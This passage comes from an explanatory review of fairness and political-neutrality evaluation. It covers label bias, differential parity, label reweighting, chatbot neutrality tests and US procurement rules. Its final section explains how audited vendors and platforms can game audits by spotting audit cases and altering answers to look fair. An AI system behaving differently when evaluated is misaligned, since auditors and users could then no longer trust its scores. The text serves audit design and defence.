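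They then tested the effect of changing the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when a model was trained to predict total cost, and 26.7% when a similar model was trained to predict active chronic illnesses. They also worked with the developer on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic illnesses among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%.

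The number of chronic illnesses is also an imperfect label, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. These missed diagnoses would probably make the true gap larger than the measured one. The researchers also found more signs of uncontrolled illness among Black patients with the same score, so the gap is unlikely to come from diagnostic habits alone.

A second measurement can also cast doubt on apparent unfairness. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) found that models for reading chest X-rays did much worse on older patients. The reference labels came from a program that searched radiologists' written reports for signs of disease. When a radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the program had labelled as showing no disease, only 64.1% of the labels were right. The labels' accuracy didn't differ significantly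 by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for the oldest patients and highest for those aged 18 to 40. Errors in the labels may therefore account for some of the models' apparent failures on older patients.

The same researchers tried the approach from the health-cost study, using length of hospital stay as the second measurement. Among patients with the same score, length of stay differed by age. Bad labels could explain this, but hospitals may also keep older patients longer. A second measurement helps only if it relates to the target property in the same way in every group.

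### How models learn biased labels

The first screen in the worked example copied the panel perfectly. How closely a real model reproduces a bias depends partly on whether it can infer which group each person belongs to.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this by adding label bias to seven datasets. They changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, trained models on the altered labels, and tested the models against unaltered labels. The panel in the worked example did the equivalent of changing 40% of the group's positive labels.

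The table shows the gap between groups in the true positive rate, the share of positive cases that a model correctly identifies. The last column shows how well a classifier could predict a person's group from the rest of their data, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Gap with no labels changed | 20% changed | All changed | Guessing the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), by gender | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
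| NIH (chest X-rays), by gender | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), by race | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Folktables (employment), by race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

A model can be harsher on one group only if its inputs reveal, at least indirectly, who is in that group. In COMPAS and Folktables the inputs reveal fairly little about this. The altered labels therefore made the models miss more positive cases in both groups, so the gap between the groups stayed small.

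Ceccon and colleagues also removed the disadvantaged group from the training data. This significantly widened the gap in only two of eight comparisons, which suggests that wrong labels can be a more serious problem than missing data. They also suggest that if 20% of a group's positive labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out of training. The evidence for this is weak, because most of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs.

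These experiments could measure the damage because the test labels were unaltered. Most evaluators take their test labels from the same source as the training labels, so a bias the model learned from that source counts as accuracy.

For evaluators in that position, the researchers propose checking whether a model is worse at separating positive from negative cases in the disadvantaged group. This check makes sense if the wrong labels are scattered at random, because people with similar records will then have different labels. But suppose the panel rejected everyone in group B who went to a particular college. A model could learn that rule and separate the accepted from the rejected perfectly, so the check would not reveal the bias.

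### Differential parity

Another approach is to give up on deciding whether the reference is right, and only measure how two sets of decisions differ. Yu, Xi and Shetty (2026), in *Differential Parity*, define two sets of decisions about the same people as relatively fair if

(R₀ − R₁) ⊥ A

Here R₀ and R₁ are the two decisions about a person, A is the person's group, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". One decision-maker can be stricter than the other, as long as the difference follows the same pattern in every group. If a recruiter rates women one point higher than a colleague does and men two points lower, the recruiter favours women relative to the colleague, but either of them could be the fair one.

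In the worked example, an acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, and the difference is the screen's verdict minus the panel's. For the screen that copies the panel, the difference is 0 for everyone, so differential parity holds. For the fair screen, the difference is 0 for everyone in group A but 1 for 20 people in group B, so differential parity fails.

Yu and colleagues measure the size of a violation with Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. They count a statistically significant result as a relative bias if d is at least 0.2 in either direction. The fair screen has a d of 0.70 in favour of group B, and the harsh screen has one of 0.70 against group B. So differential parity distinguishes two screens that have the same agreement score.

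A screen that copies the panel still gets the best result on this measure. Its advantage over comparing error rates is that it doesn't count the 20 extra acceptances as mistakes. Saying that the screen favours group B compared with the panel is the same as saying that the panel favours group A compared with the screen, so the measure can't show which of them is at fault. It can therefore support only a claim of relative fairness, such as that replacing the panel with the screen would not make things worse for group B. That could be useful to know, but it doesn't account for the 20 qualified people whom both reject.

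The test also doesn't fully match the definition, because Cohen's d compares only averages. Suppose a screen matches the panel's decisions for everyone in group A, but in group B it rejects 20 people the panel accepted and accepts 20 the panel rejected. The differences in group B cancel out, so d is 0 despite the 40 disagreements.

### A reference that most people accept

Yu and colleagues suggest that an admissions committee could establish something stronger than relative fairness by assembling past decisions that most decision-makers and applicants agree were fair, then comparing later decisions with them. They argue that people usually find it easier to make acceptable decisions than to specify exactly what fairness requires, especially when a committee weighs many factors.

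The later decisions will be about different people, so the researchers can't subtract one set from the other directly. Instead, they train a model on the first set and measure how far each set departs from the model's predictions within each group. Subtracting one departure from the other cancels the model's bias, provided its errors are similar for both sets of people.

The proposal usefully makes an institution choose its standard openly, and it lets colleges with different ideas of fairness choose different references. But people can agree that decisions were fair without being able to notice the mistakes. In the worked example, they would see that the panel accepted 80 qualified people, but they would have to re-examine the rejected applications to find the other 20 qualified people. If group B is small, most people might also accept a reference that most of group B would reject.

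The researchers' case study illustrates the risk. At a PhD programme in computing, five committee members rated each applicant separately and then agreed on a joint rating. The researchers tested whether the members favoured applicants with American degrees, treating the joint rating as ground truth. In 2022, one member rated those applicants significantly lower than the committee did (d = 0.52), and the researchers suggest warning that member.

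However, the joint rating favoured American degrees more than four of the five members had individually, although only the difference from that one member was statistically significant. The fifth member had favoured them most, and Yu and colleagues suggest that this person may have persuaded the rest. If so, the joint rating may reflect one person's preference, and the warning would go to the member furthest from it.

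The researchers also found no relative bias between the joint ratings of 2022 and 2023, and take this as confirmation of the ratings' quality. But the comparison is evidence of reliability rather than validity, because four of the five members served in both years and a lasting preference for American degrees would produce the same result.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that decisions matching a biased reference can themselves be biased, and that companies might use such a match to justify themselves. They recommend outside checks on the reference. Most of the evidence for fairness would then come from those checks, and popular acceptance would add relatively little.

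### How wrong the labels would have to be

An evaluator who can't check the labels can still work out how many would have to be wrong to change the conclusion. The screen that copies the panel appears to reject no qualified people in either group. If 1% of the 200 labels are wrong, the screen could be rejecting 2 of 32 qualified people in group B, or 6%, and none in group A. If 5% are wrong, it could be rejecting 10 of 40, or 25%. If 10% are wrong, it could be rejecting as many as 40%, as in the worked example.

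Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, automate this sort of calculation, called sensitivity analysis. The evaluator draws a diagram of what may have influenced the labels and sets a limit on the share of labels that are wrong. A program then finds the smallest and largest values of a fairness measure that are consistent with the data.

The method also covers selection bias, as when a bank knows repayment outcomes only for the people it lent to, and cases where an organisation influences the outcomes it later uses as labels. For example, if a bank charges one group higher interest, more of that group may default, and the group will look riskier even though every record is accurate.

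Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to study fairness. All had at least one of the three problems, and about 60% had all three. Measures that depend on the labels in more complicated ways were generally more fragile. Statistical parity was the most robust, and measures based on how many acceptances are correct were the least robust.

On the Adult income data, allowing 5% of the labels to be wrong and 5% of the population to be missing at the same time was enough for the largest possible gap in error rates to reach the measure's maximum value. This worst-case result means that the data cannot rule out such a gap, not that the gap is likely.

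Evaluators can narrow the range by adding assumptions, but these can be misleading. For COMPAS, an evaluator could assume that everyone with a recorded offence did reoffend, and that the people caught in each group were a random sample of that group's reoffenders. Within each group, the tool would then have missed the same share of all reoffenders as of those caught, and the evaluator could calculate that share exactly.

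The same reasoning would fail in the worked example. Suppose an evaluator assumed that the panel had accepted a random sample of the qualified people in group B. The screen accepted everyone in that sample, so the evaluator would conclude that it rejects no qualified people in the group, when it actually rejects 40% of them. A screen can copy the panel's mistakes only if they follow some pattern in the applications, which means they aren't random. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, so that the evaluator can see which ones are responsible for the result.

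### Unequal scores from correct labels

Even with perfect labels, a good model can have different error rates in different groups. Suppose that in both groups, patients with a certain symptom have an 80% chance of needing extra care and patients without it have a 20% chance. A model selects everyone with the symptom for extra care. In group A, 50 of 100 patients have the symptom, and in group B, 20 of 100 do.

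In group A, 50 patients need care and the model finds 40 of them, or 80%. In group B, 32 patients need care and it finds 16, or 50%. The model treats patients with the same symptom identically and classifies 80% of patients in each group correctly, and the symptom means the same thing in both groups. The gap between 80% and 50% therefore doesn't by itself show that the model neglects group B.

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) conclude that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness, even when the data represent the population well. They analyse the best possible predictor under several assumptions about how groups differ. When the predictor can use all the relevant information, including group membership, a given score means the same risk in every group, but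 error rates usually differ.

They recommend that evaluators state their assumptions about why the groups differ and, in addition to the usual comparison, run one that weights patients to give the groups similar characteristics. In the example above, comparing patients with the same symptom would make the gap disappear.

Adjusting for a recorded symptom can also hide unfairness. If doctors record the symptom less often in group B because they examine those patients less carefully, the adjustment removes part of the unfairness the evaluator was looking for. Pfohl and colleagues limit their argument to cases where predicting outcomes accurately from past data is consistent with the fairness goal. They also warn that when the data are unrepresentative, both the usual comparison and the adjusted one may be invalid unless the evaluator knows something about how people came to be included.

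### Correcting the labels

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, propose correcting for biased labels by giving some training examples more weight, without changing the labels.

They assume that true labels exist and satisfy some fairness criterion, such as equal acceptance rates. They also assume that the people who produced the observed labels were trying to be accurate, so the observed labels are as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows. If the criterion is equal acceptance rates, these assumptions imply that the bias multiplies the odds of acceptance by the same factor for everyone in a group.

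Suppose the panel cuts the odds of acceptance for group B to a third of what they should be. Someone who should have a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1) then has a 25% chance (1 to 3), and someone who should have an 80% chance (4 to 1) has a 57% chance (4 to 3). Counting each acceptance in group B three times as heavily as each rejection restores the right odds for both. Nobody knows the factor in advance, so the method adjusts the weights and retrains the model until the model meets the fairness criterion.

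Jiang and Nachum tested the method on images of handwritten digits whose true labels are known. They changed 20% of the training labels to "2" and set a target that 2s make up 10% of the predictions, their true frequency. Accuracy on the true labels was 88.2% without correction and 96.2% with it, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on the true labels.

This is good evidence that the method works when its user knows how common each true label is. In hiring, that would mean knowing what share of each group is qualified. If the company assumes that the shares are equal when in fact only 30 people in group B are qualified, the method will change labels that were already right.

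The assumption about the form of the bias also matters. Multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor has the most effect on borderline cases and none on people who are certain to be accepted or rejected. The panel in the worked example rejected 20 people who were clearly qualified, so its bias doesn't have this form. Reweighting might still raise the number accepted in group B from 30 to 50, but the extra 20 could include unqualified people.

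The company also cannot use agreement with the old labels to check whether the correction worked. On the Adult data, the method reduced the violation of equal acceptance rates from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate, measured against the original labels, rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. If those labels are biased, a successful correction should produce some disagreements with them, just as the fair screen in the worked example differs from the panel on 20 people.

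A more direct approach is to re-examine some of the rejected applications. If the company checked a random half of the 70 people rejected in group B, it could expect to find about 10 qualified people, whereas a similar check in group A would find none. This would show roughly how biased the labels were, without assuming that the groups are equally qualified. But the second examination has to be better than the first, because reviewers who share the panel's prejudice would probably reject the same people again.

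## Measuring political neutrality

Fairness is harder to measure on political questions than in hiring, where a better panel could correct the mistake of rejecting a qualified applicant. People disagree about which political views are right and about what a fair answer from a chatbot would look like, so some will think any neutral reference an evaluator chooses favours the other side.

Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that true neutrality is impossible, since a moderate opinion is itself a political position and the same answer can seem neutral to one person and biased to another. Developers and researchers have still tried to measure neutrality, and the American government now asks for it in the models it buys. OpenAI checks answers against its own written rules. Anthropic compares how a model answers requests from opposite political sides. Forum AI uses rules it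 developed with experts, and a team based mostly at Berkeley asked thousands of people whether they approved of the answers.

### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test covering 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. The immigration prompts include a complaint about "racist border militarization", a claim that the country is being invaded, and a neutral question about the border's role in security and the economy.

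A version of GPT-5 grades the answers for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing to engage without a valid reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged prompts caused most of the bias, and charged liberal prompts had a larger effect than charged conservative ones.

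OpenAI also wrote reference responses to illustrate what counts as objective under its Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour. It used them to develop the grading instructions and check that the grader's scores were accurate. A chatbot doesn't lose marks for wording its answer differently from the reference, so the score measures agreement with OpenAI's rules rather than with particular texts.

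Even the reference responses did not score zero. OpenAI's only explanation is that the grading is strict. This is plausible because OpenAI tells the grader to list every relevant issue, and a grader looking for faults will probably find one in almost any answer to a charged question. But the references might also contain some real bias. OpenAI wrote both the references and the grading instructions, so a mismatch between them doesn't show which is wrong.

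The references' own score affects how to interpret the other scores. Suppose the references score 0.05 and a new model lowers the score from 0.10 to 0.07. The score has fallen by 30%, but its distance from the references' score has fallen by 60%. If the references score close to zero, the two percentages are nearly the same.

OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. The company acknowledges that the rate is low partly because few people ask politically slanted questions. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, a tenth of those could be biased without the overall figure exceeding 0.01%.

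The five categories help identify what kind of bias a model has, and OpenAI says it published them partly so that others could hold it to its principles. But the test only measures how closely ChatGPT follows OpenAI's idea of neutrality, so it won't reassure someone who thinks that idea leans to one side.

### Requests from opposite sides

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests a chatbot without a separate reference answer. The evaluator sends it two requests on the same topic from opposing perspectives, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy, and each answer serves as the reference for the other. The method resembles changing a user's stated identity, except that the request also changes, so the answers should differ in content but match in quality.

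Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers to each pair were similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would do badly.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
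| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic considers the differences among the top four very small. It also warns that the Claude models, Grok and Llama ran with their usual system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Claude's system prompt includes instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic has found that such instructions can make a substantial difference. GPT-5's 89% may therefore understate how even-handed ChatGPT is for ordinary users.

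A separate score measured how often a model acknowledged the opposing view within a single answer. Opus 4.1 did so 46% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 35%. A model can be perfectly even-handed by writing two equally one-sided essays, which is reasonable if the user asked for an essay but less so if they asked for an opinion.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, about the same as the previous year's models. The test can still identify a model as uneven as Llama 4, but the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish well between them. These scores could mean that the models are nearly as even-handed as they can be, or that their remaining bias is of a kind the test doesn't measure.

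Anthropic notes that there is no agreed definition of political bias, that other measures might give quite different results, and that models would look less even-handed if the test covered more aspects of an answer. The test mainly covers American politics. It also covers only one reply at a time, so it would miss a bias that emerged over a long conversation. Anthropic has published the prompts and grading instructions, and it is working with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models handle free expression and politics.

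### Agreement between graders

Because Claude was grading Claude, Anthropic checked the grades by having other models grade some of the same answers. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. In a similar evaluation with human graders, agreement was 85%, and Anthropic concludes that the models were substantially more consistent than people.

These percentages are not corrected for chance, however, and most pairs passed. The average score in the table is about 90%. At that pass rate, chance would produce 82% agreement, so 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.56. If the human graders passed only half of their pairs, their 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, higher than the models'. Without the pass rates, the comparison is weak evidence of who was more consistent.

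The cases on which graders disagree matter too. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compares GPT-5's grades with Claude's on a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders differed most on Llama 4's answers. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers that Claude failed. In some of these pairs, one answer sounded helpful and neutral but avoided the request, for example by observing that the issue is complex and people have different views. In others, both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive.

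The two graders received the same instructions, so they evidently applied somewhat different standards of "even-handed." Claude's standard seems closer to the one Anthropic intended, although Anthropic notes that it couldn't set exactly the same pass threshold for both.

The choice of grader can also change the overall score. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had three models from different developers grade the same pairs of answers with a method based on Anthropic's. The share of pairs graded even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% across graders. This 11-point difference is larger than the gap between Gemini and GPT-5 in Anthropic's results. But the graders agreed on which topics were worst, so the method may be better at locating a bias than at measuring its size.

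### Rules from experts

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies can't credibly grade their own products and that ordinary raters lack the necessary knowledge. For Forum AI's test of how chatbots handle the news, they interviewed senior people from fields such as journalism, intelligence, law and economics. They then turned the experts' reasoning into written rules that an automated judge could apply.

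The experts decided that no single rule would work for every prompt, so the judge classifies each prompt and applies the standard for its type. If a user asks for an argument for a policy, a faithful one-sided argument counts as neutral, but a refusal does not. If the prompt contains a false premise, the model should correct it without overcorrecting. If the user asks what the government should do, the model should present the main positions without steering.

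Two experts independently labelled about 160 answers as neutral or not, to test whether the rules were clear. Their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The automated judge scored 0.86 against the final labels on F1, which combines the share of the judge's labels that are right with the share of the correct labels that it finds. When the experts judged whether a biased answer leaned left, right or neither way, alpha was 0.65, slightly below the researchers' minimum of 0.67.

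These figures are respectable, but they measure reliability rather than validity. The case for the standard's neutrality has to rest on the choice of experts and how they reached their conclusions. Forum AI looked for experts with different political and professional backgrounds and has a bipartisan advisory board.

Goldfarb and colleagues base their case for experts on research showing that expert judgement is reliable when a field has regular patterns and gives people feedback. Doctors often find out whether a diagnosis was right, but although journalists get complaints, nobody can tell them whether an article was neutral. The case for experts therefore seems stronger for judging evidence and sources than for deciding how to present a disagreement about values.

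In the study, a judge built with expert guidance agreed with expert labels of poor sources with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for two AI agents that wrote their own criteria without seeing any labels. This suggests that the agents could not guess what the experts wanted, but it doesn't show that expert rules would be better than other definitions of neutrality.

The researchers acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might label the answers differently, and they plan to test this with more experts. They also plan to record cases where experts reasonably disagree, which would improve on the current system of giving every answer a single correct label.

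### Approval from both sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) hold in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of people who disagree. They therefore define a neutral answer by how people on each side of an issue react to it.

Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval that an answer gets from each side, from 0 to 1. One answer beats another if at least one side likes it more and neither side likes it less. The answers that no other answer beats make up the Pareto frontier, P. The neutral answer y* is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval:

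y* = arg min |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, for y in P

Stray and colleagues call this maximum equal approval. The definition needs both parts. An answer that everybody hates has a gap of zero, but it isn't on the frontier if both sides prefer another answer. An answer can also be on the frontier but have a large gap, because one side loves it and the other hates it.

The researchers chose 20 issues that depend mainly on values, including abortion, gun control and immigration, and adapted ten questions on each from Reddit posts. Five models answered every question in their usual way. GPT 5.4 also answered each question from each side's perspective and wrote a balanced version, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about tradeoffs. Each of 7,434 Americans stated a position on four issues and rated one answer per issue without knowing which model had written it.

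The table shows average approval across all issues. The last column shows the share of issues on which each kind of response was found to be the neutral one.

| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
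| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

Liberals liked the default answers of every model except Grok noticeably more than conservatives did. Grok had almost no gap on average, but that average combines issues where conservatives liked its answers more with issues where liberals did. Both sides also preferred GPT's balanced answers, so Grok was never the neutral choice.

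GPT's default answers had a gap of 0.12, and simply asking for a paragraph from each side reduced it to 0.01. Each side scored these balanced answers slightly lower, by about 0.06, than answers that took its own side. The drop was larger on some issues, including 26% among conservatives on abortion. Some people objected to hearing the other side at all, and one participant wrote that school vouchers do not have two sides.

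Stray and colleagues call the approval high, which is a little generous. Every issue had at least one response that scored above 0.60 with both sides, but 0.5 is the midpoint of the scale and 0.75 corresponds to "agree", so people on average were mildly positive about these answers.

The study also asked participants whether each answer was fair, and balanced answers scored at most 2% lower on average than answers that took the participant's own side. So people thought a one-sided answer was about as fair as a balanced one, provided it agreed with them. This is a good reason not to rely on fairness ratings from one group, and it supports a definition that requires approval from both.

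Another advantage is that the sides can differ from issue to issue. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly test for a liberal or conservative slant, but opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to that divide. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which positions count as sides. The study used two per issue. For wider use, the researchers suggest including a position when enough people hold it, even if it isn't especially plausible.

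### Refusals, empty answers and false balance

Three kinds of bad answer help show how the standards differ. The first is a refusal. The second is an empty balanced answer, which says only that an issue is complicated and people disagree. The third is false balance, which presents two factual claims as equally credible even though the evidence clearly favours one. The table gives the likely result for each under each standard, based on the published descriptions.

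| Standard | Refusal | Empty balanced answer | False balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rules | Penalised unless justified | Could pass | Could pass |
| Anthropic's opposite requests | Counted separately | Depends on the grader | Could pass |
| Goldfarb and colleagues' expert rules | Fails if the user asked for an argument | Could pass on some questions | Fails |
| Stray and colleagues' equal approval | Loses to an answer both sides prefer | Loses to an answer both sides prefer | Could win |

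Refusals are a problem for any test based on symmetry, because a model that refuses both sides has treated them equally. Anthropic's description requires helpful engagement with both requests, and the company reports refusal rates separately, from near zero for Grok to 9% for Llama. In Amayuelas and colleagues' version, a pair counts as even-handed if the model declines both requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Stray and colleagues accept that refusing can be a form of neutrality but think a neutral model should do more.

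An empty balanced answer is harder to catch because it looks like an attempt to help. It doesn't dismiss the user, express an opinion or favour a side, so it falls outside most of OpenAI's categories, although a strict grader might treat it as a refusal. It would fail the expert rules if the user had asked for an argument, but might pass if they had asked what the government should do. Under equal approval, a more substantial answer should beat it, because participants complained about generic talking points, but only if the researchers include such an answer in the comparison.

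False balance is the most serious of the three because it can mislead people. If a user asks whether the climate is warming, a chatbot might give a paragraph to each side. OpenAI's rules require balanced coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, so they allow a direct answer, but none of the five categories clearly penalises the false balance. In Anthropic's test, a model could score well by finding equally impressive evidence for both claims. An honest model might score worse because it would say that one claim has much less evidence. Anthropic asks Claude to be accurate, and to offer multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but the even-handedness score doesn't measure accuracy.

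Only the expert rules explicitly forbid treating strong and weak evidence as equivalent. Someone still has to decide which evidence is strong, but expertise is clearly relevant to that decision.

Measuring neutrality by equal approval could favour false balance. For example, people who accept a scientific finding might rate an accurate answer 0.8, while people who reject the finding rate it 0.3. A misleading answer that treats the finding as an open question might get 0.6 from both groups. Neither answer is rated higher by both groups, so both are on the frontier, but only the misleading one counts as neutral because both groups rate it equally.

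Stray and colleagues expect this to happen less often than critics might fear. They argue that most real controversies involve values as well as facts, and that people will give lower ratings to misleading arguments for the other side. They also note that excluding a widely held view can drive its supporters away from shared sources of information. But their study didn't include purely factual questions, and they leave the question of whether equal approval encourages accuracy to future work. Until that work is done, it seems safer to use the definition only for disagreements about values.

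### Changing the language

All four groups did their main testing on American politics. Amayuelas and colleagues examined whether what a model treats as neutral stays the same across languages. They tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, such as immigration, healthcare and AI regulation.

For each combination of model, language and topic, they asked the model for ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral ones. They converted the passages into numerical representations of their meaning, trained a simple classifier to separate those in favour from those against, and used it to find where the neutral passages fell between the two. The reference is the model's own account of each side, so they could measure whether a neutral passage in Thai was closer to the supporting arguments than one in English without defining a correct midpoint.

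Of the systematic variation in the position of the neutral passages, 62% involved the language and only 12% involved the model, with the topic accounting for the rest. No language consistently moved the passages towards one side, but a language might move them towards the supporters on one topic and towards the opponents on another. This pattern was similar across models from different companies, so switching to another model would do little to remove it.

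However, systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% came from differences between passages that the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language. These passages differed mainly because the researchers had worded the requests differently, so the response to a single prompt is a poor guide to a model's position, even in English.

The researchers also graded 12,318 pairs of supporting and opposing passages for even-handedness. With their chosen grader, 14.5% failed, most often on gender, immigration and climate change. The pairs that the grader found imbalanced favoured the supporting side 11.5 times as often as the opposing side. Some of this imbalance could be appropriate, for instance if the evidence on a climate question is stronger for one side, but the grade doesn't distinguish that from bias.

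The language result calls for some caution because the researchers used only one translation of each phrase, so some of the apparent effect may come from particular word choices. Swapping synonyms within a language moved the neutral passages by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for changing the language, which suggests that word choice doesn't explain the whole effect. The classifier also matched human ratings only moderately on individual passages, though it matched them better on topic averages.

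Legitimate cultural differences could explain some of the variation too. Still, a model's good score in English is weak evidence about how it treats people who use it in Arabic or Swahili. OpenAI says its early results suggest that the main kinds of bias are the same across regions, but the amount of bias could still be much greater in some languages than in others.

### What American agencies require

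In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the rules. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests with pairs of political prompts, but the memo doesn't make these tests compulsory.

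The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a contract clause that prohibits a model's default behaviour from systematically favouring any party, ideology or viewpoint. Contractors must document tests for bias, including prompt pairs "where feasible", and check every year that the model still complies. The clause describes the test questions as both provided by the contractor and defined by the government, so it isn't clear who would choose them. It also doesn't set a passing score.

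The Pentagon issued its own guidance in October 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that compliance with the White House rules is mandatory, but that officials can choose which documents to require based on each purchase's risk.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the White House memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and doesn't require independent testing. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations call the neutrality requirements ill-defined and urge the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, to remove them from its standard contract terms.

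The agency largely did so. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the new terms mostly drop the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building in partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make reasonable efforts to ensure that their models answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also tell the government within seven days if a model change materially increases bias.

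The new terms took effect on 19 October 2026, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. They let the government run its own automated tests for bias and unsolicited ideological content, which could provide some of the independent checking that Hickok wants. To run those tests, officials would have to decide what counts as a neutral answer.

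## How evaluated parties can game the comparison

A vendor that knows the test questions in advance can prepare for them, no matter who writes them. For example, a hiring screen that had stored the panel's verdicts on the audit set would match them perfectly, but the company would learn nothing about how the screen treats applicants outside that set.

When a vendor knows the reference cases in advance, a high score shows only that it could produce the right answers to those cases. To conclude anything about other applicants, the company has to assume that the screen treats audited and ordinary applications the same way. A low score is more informative, because a vendor that could have prepared and still did badly probably has a real problem.

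The comparison assumes that the scored decisions represent the vendor's ordinary ones. This assumption can fail if the vendor can tell audit cases from ordinary ones and treats them differently, or if it influences which cases, or which versions of a case, the examiner scores. For example, a company might publish a sample of its decisions as proof of fairness, but choose the sample to make itself look fair. A vendor might also connect the examiner to a different system from the one its customers use.

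*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) mentions two incidents involving Meta. Scientists found inconsistencies in data that Meta had given them for research, and critics later found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study of its effects. Both incidents made the scientists' results less reliable, though neither proves that Meta meant to mislead anyone.

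### Private labels

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues analyse an auditor who sends a platform a set of cases and compares the platform's approval rates for two groups. The result of this statistical parity test is easy to fake because it doesn't depend on whether any answer is correct. A platform whose real system favours one group can approve more people from the other group during the audit without changing anything for its users.

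Examiners can make this kind of gaming harder by collecting their own correct answers to the same cases. The platform's answers then have to show equal approval rates and be accurate enough to be believable.

Suppose the examiner's labels approve 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. The vendor's screen approves the same numbers but disagrees with the labels on 20 of the 200 people, or 10%. To hide the gap between the groups, the vendor has to turn 20 of its 70 rejections in group B into approvals. If five of the 70 were mistakes and the vendor corrects all five, the other 15 changes are new errors, so the total rises to 30, or 15%. If it picks the 20 at random, the error rate will be about 19%. An examiner who tolerates 12% disagreement would catch the vendor in both cases, but one who tolerates 20% would accept the altered screen and miss the 20-point gap in approval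 rates.

The labels protect the examiner only while they are private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a platform that knows what the examiner considers believable can always appear both fair and honest, if some set of answers meets both conditions. In the example, a vendor that knew the labels could give answers with equal approval rates and a 10% error rate, the same as the honest screen's.

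The researchers then measured how much unfairness a platform could hide from an examiner with private labels. The two tasks were predicting from census data whether people in Minnesota had a job, and recognising features such as smiles in photographs of celebrities. Altered answers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. They then set the examiner's tolerance at the error rate of the best model they had trained, and increased the number of cases from 100 to 5,000.

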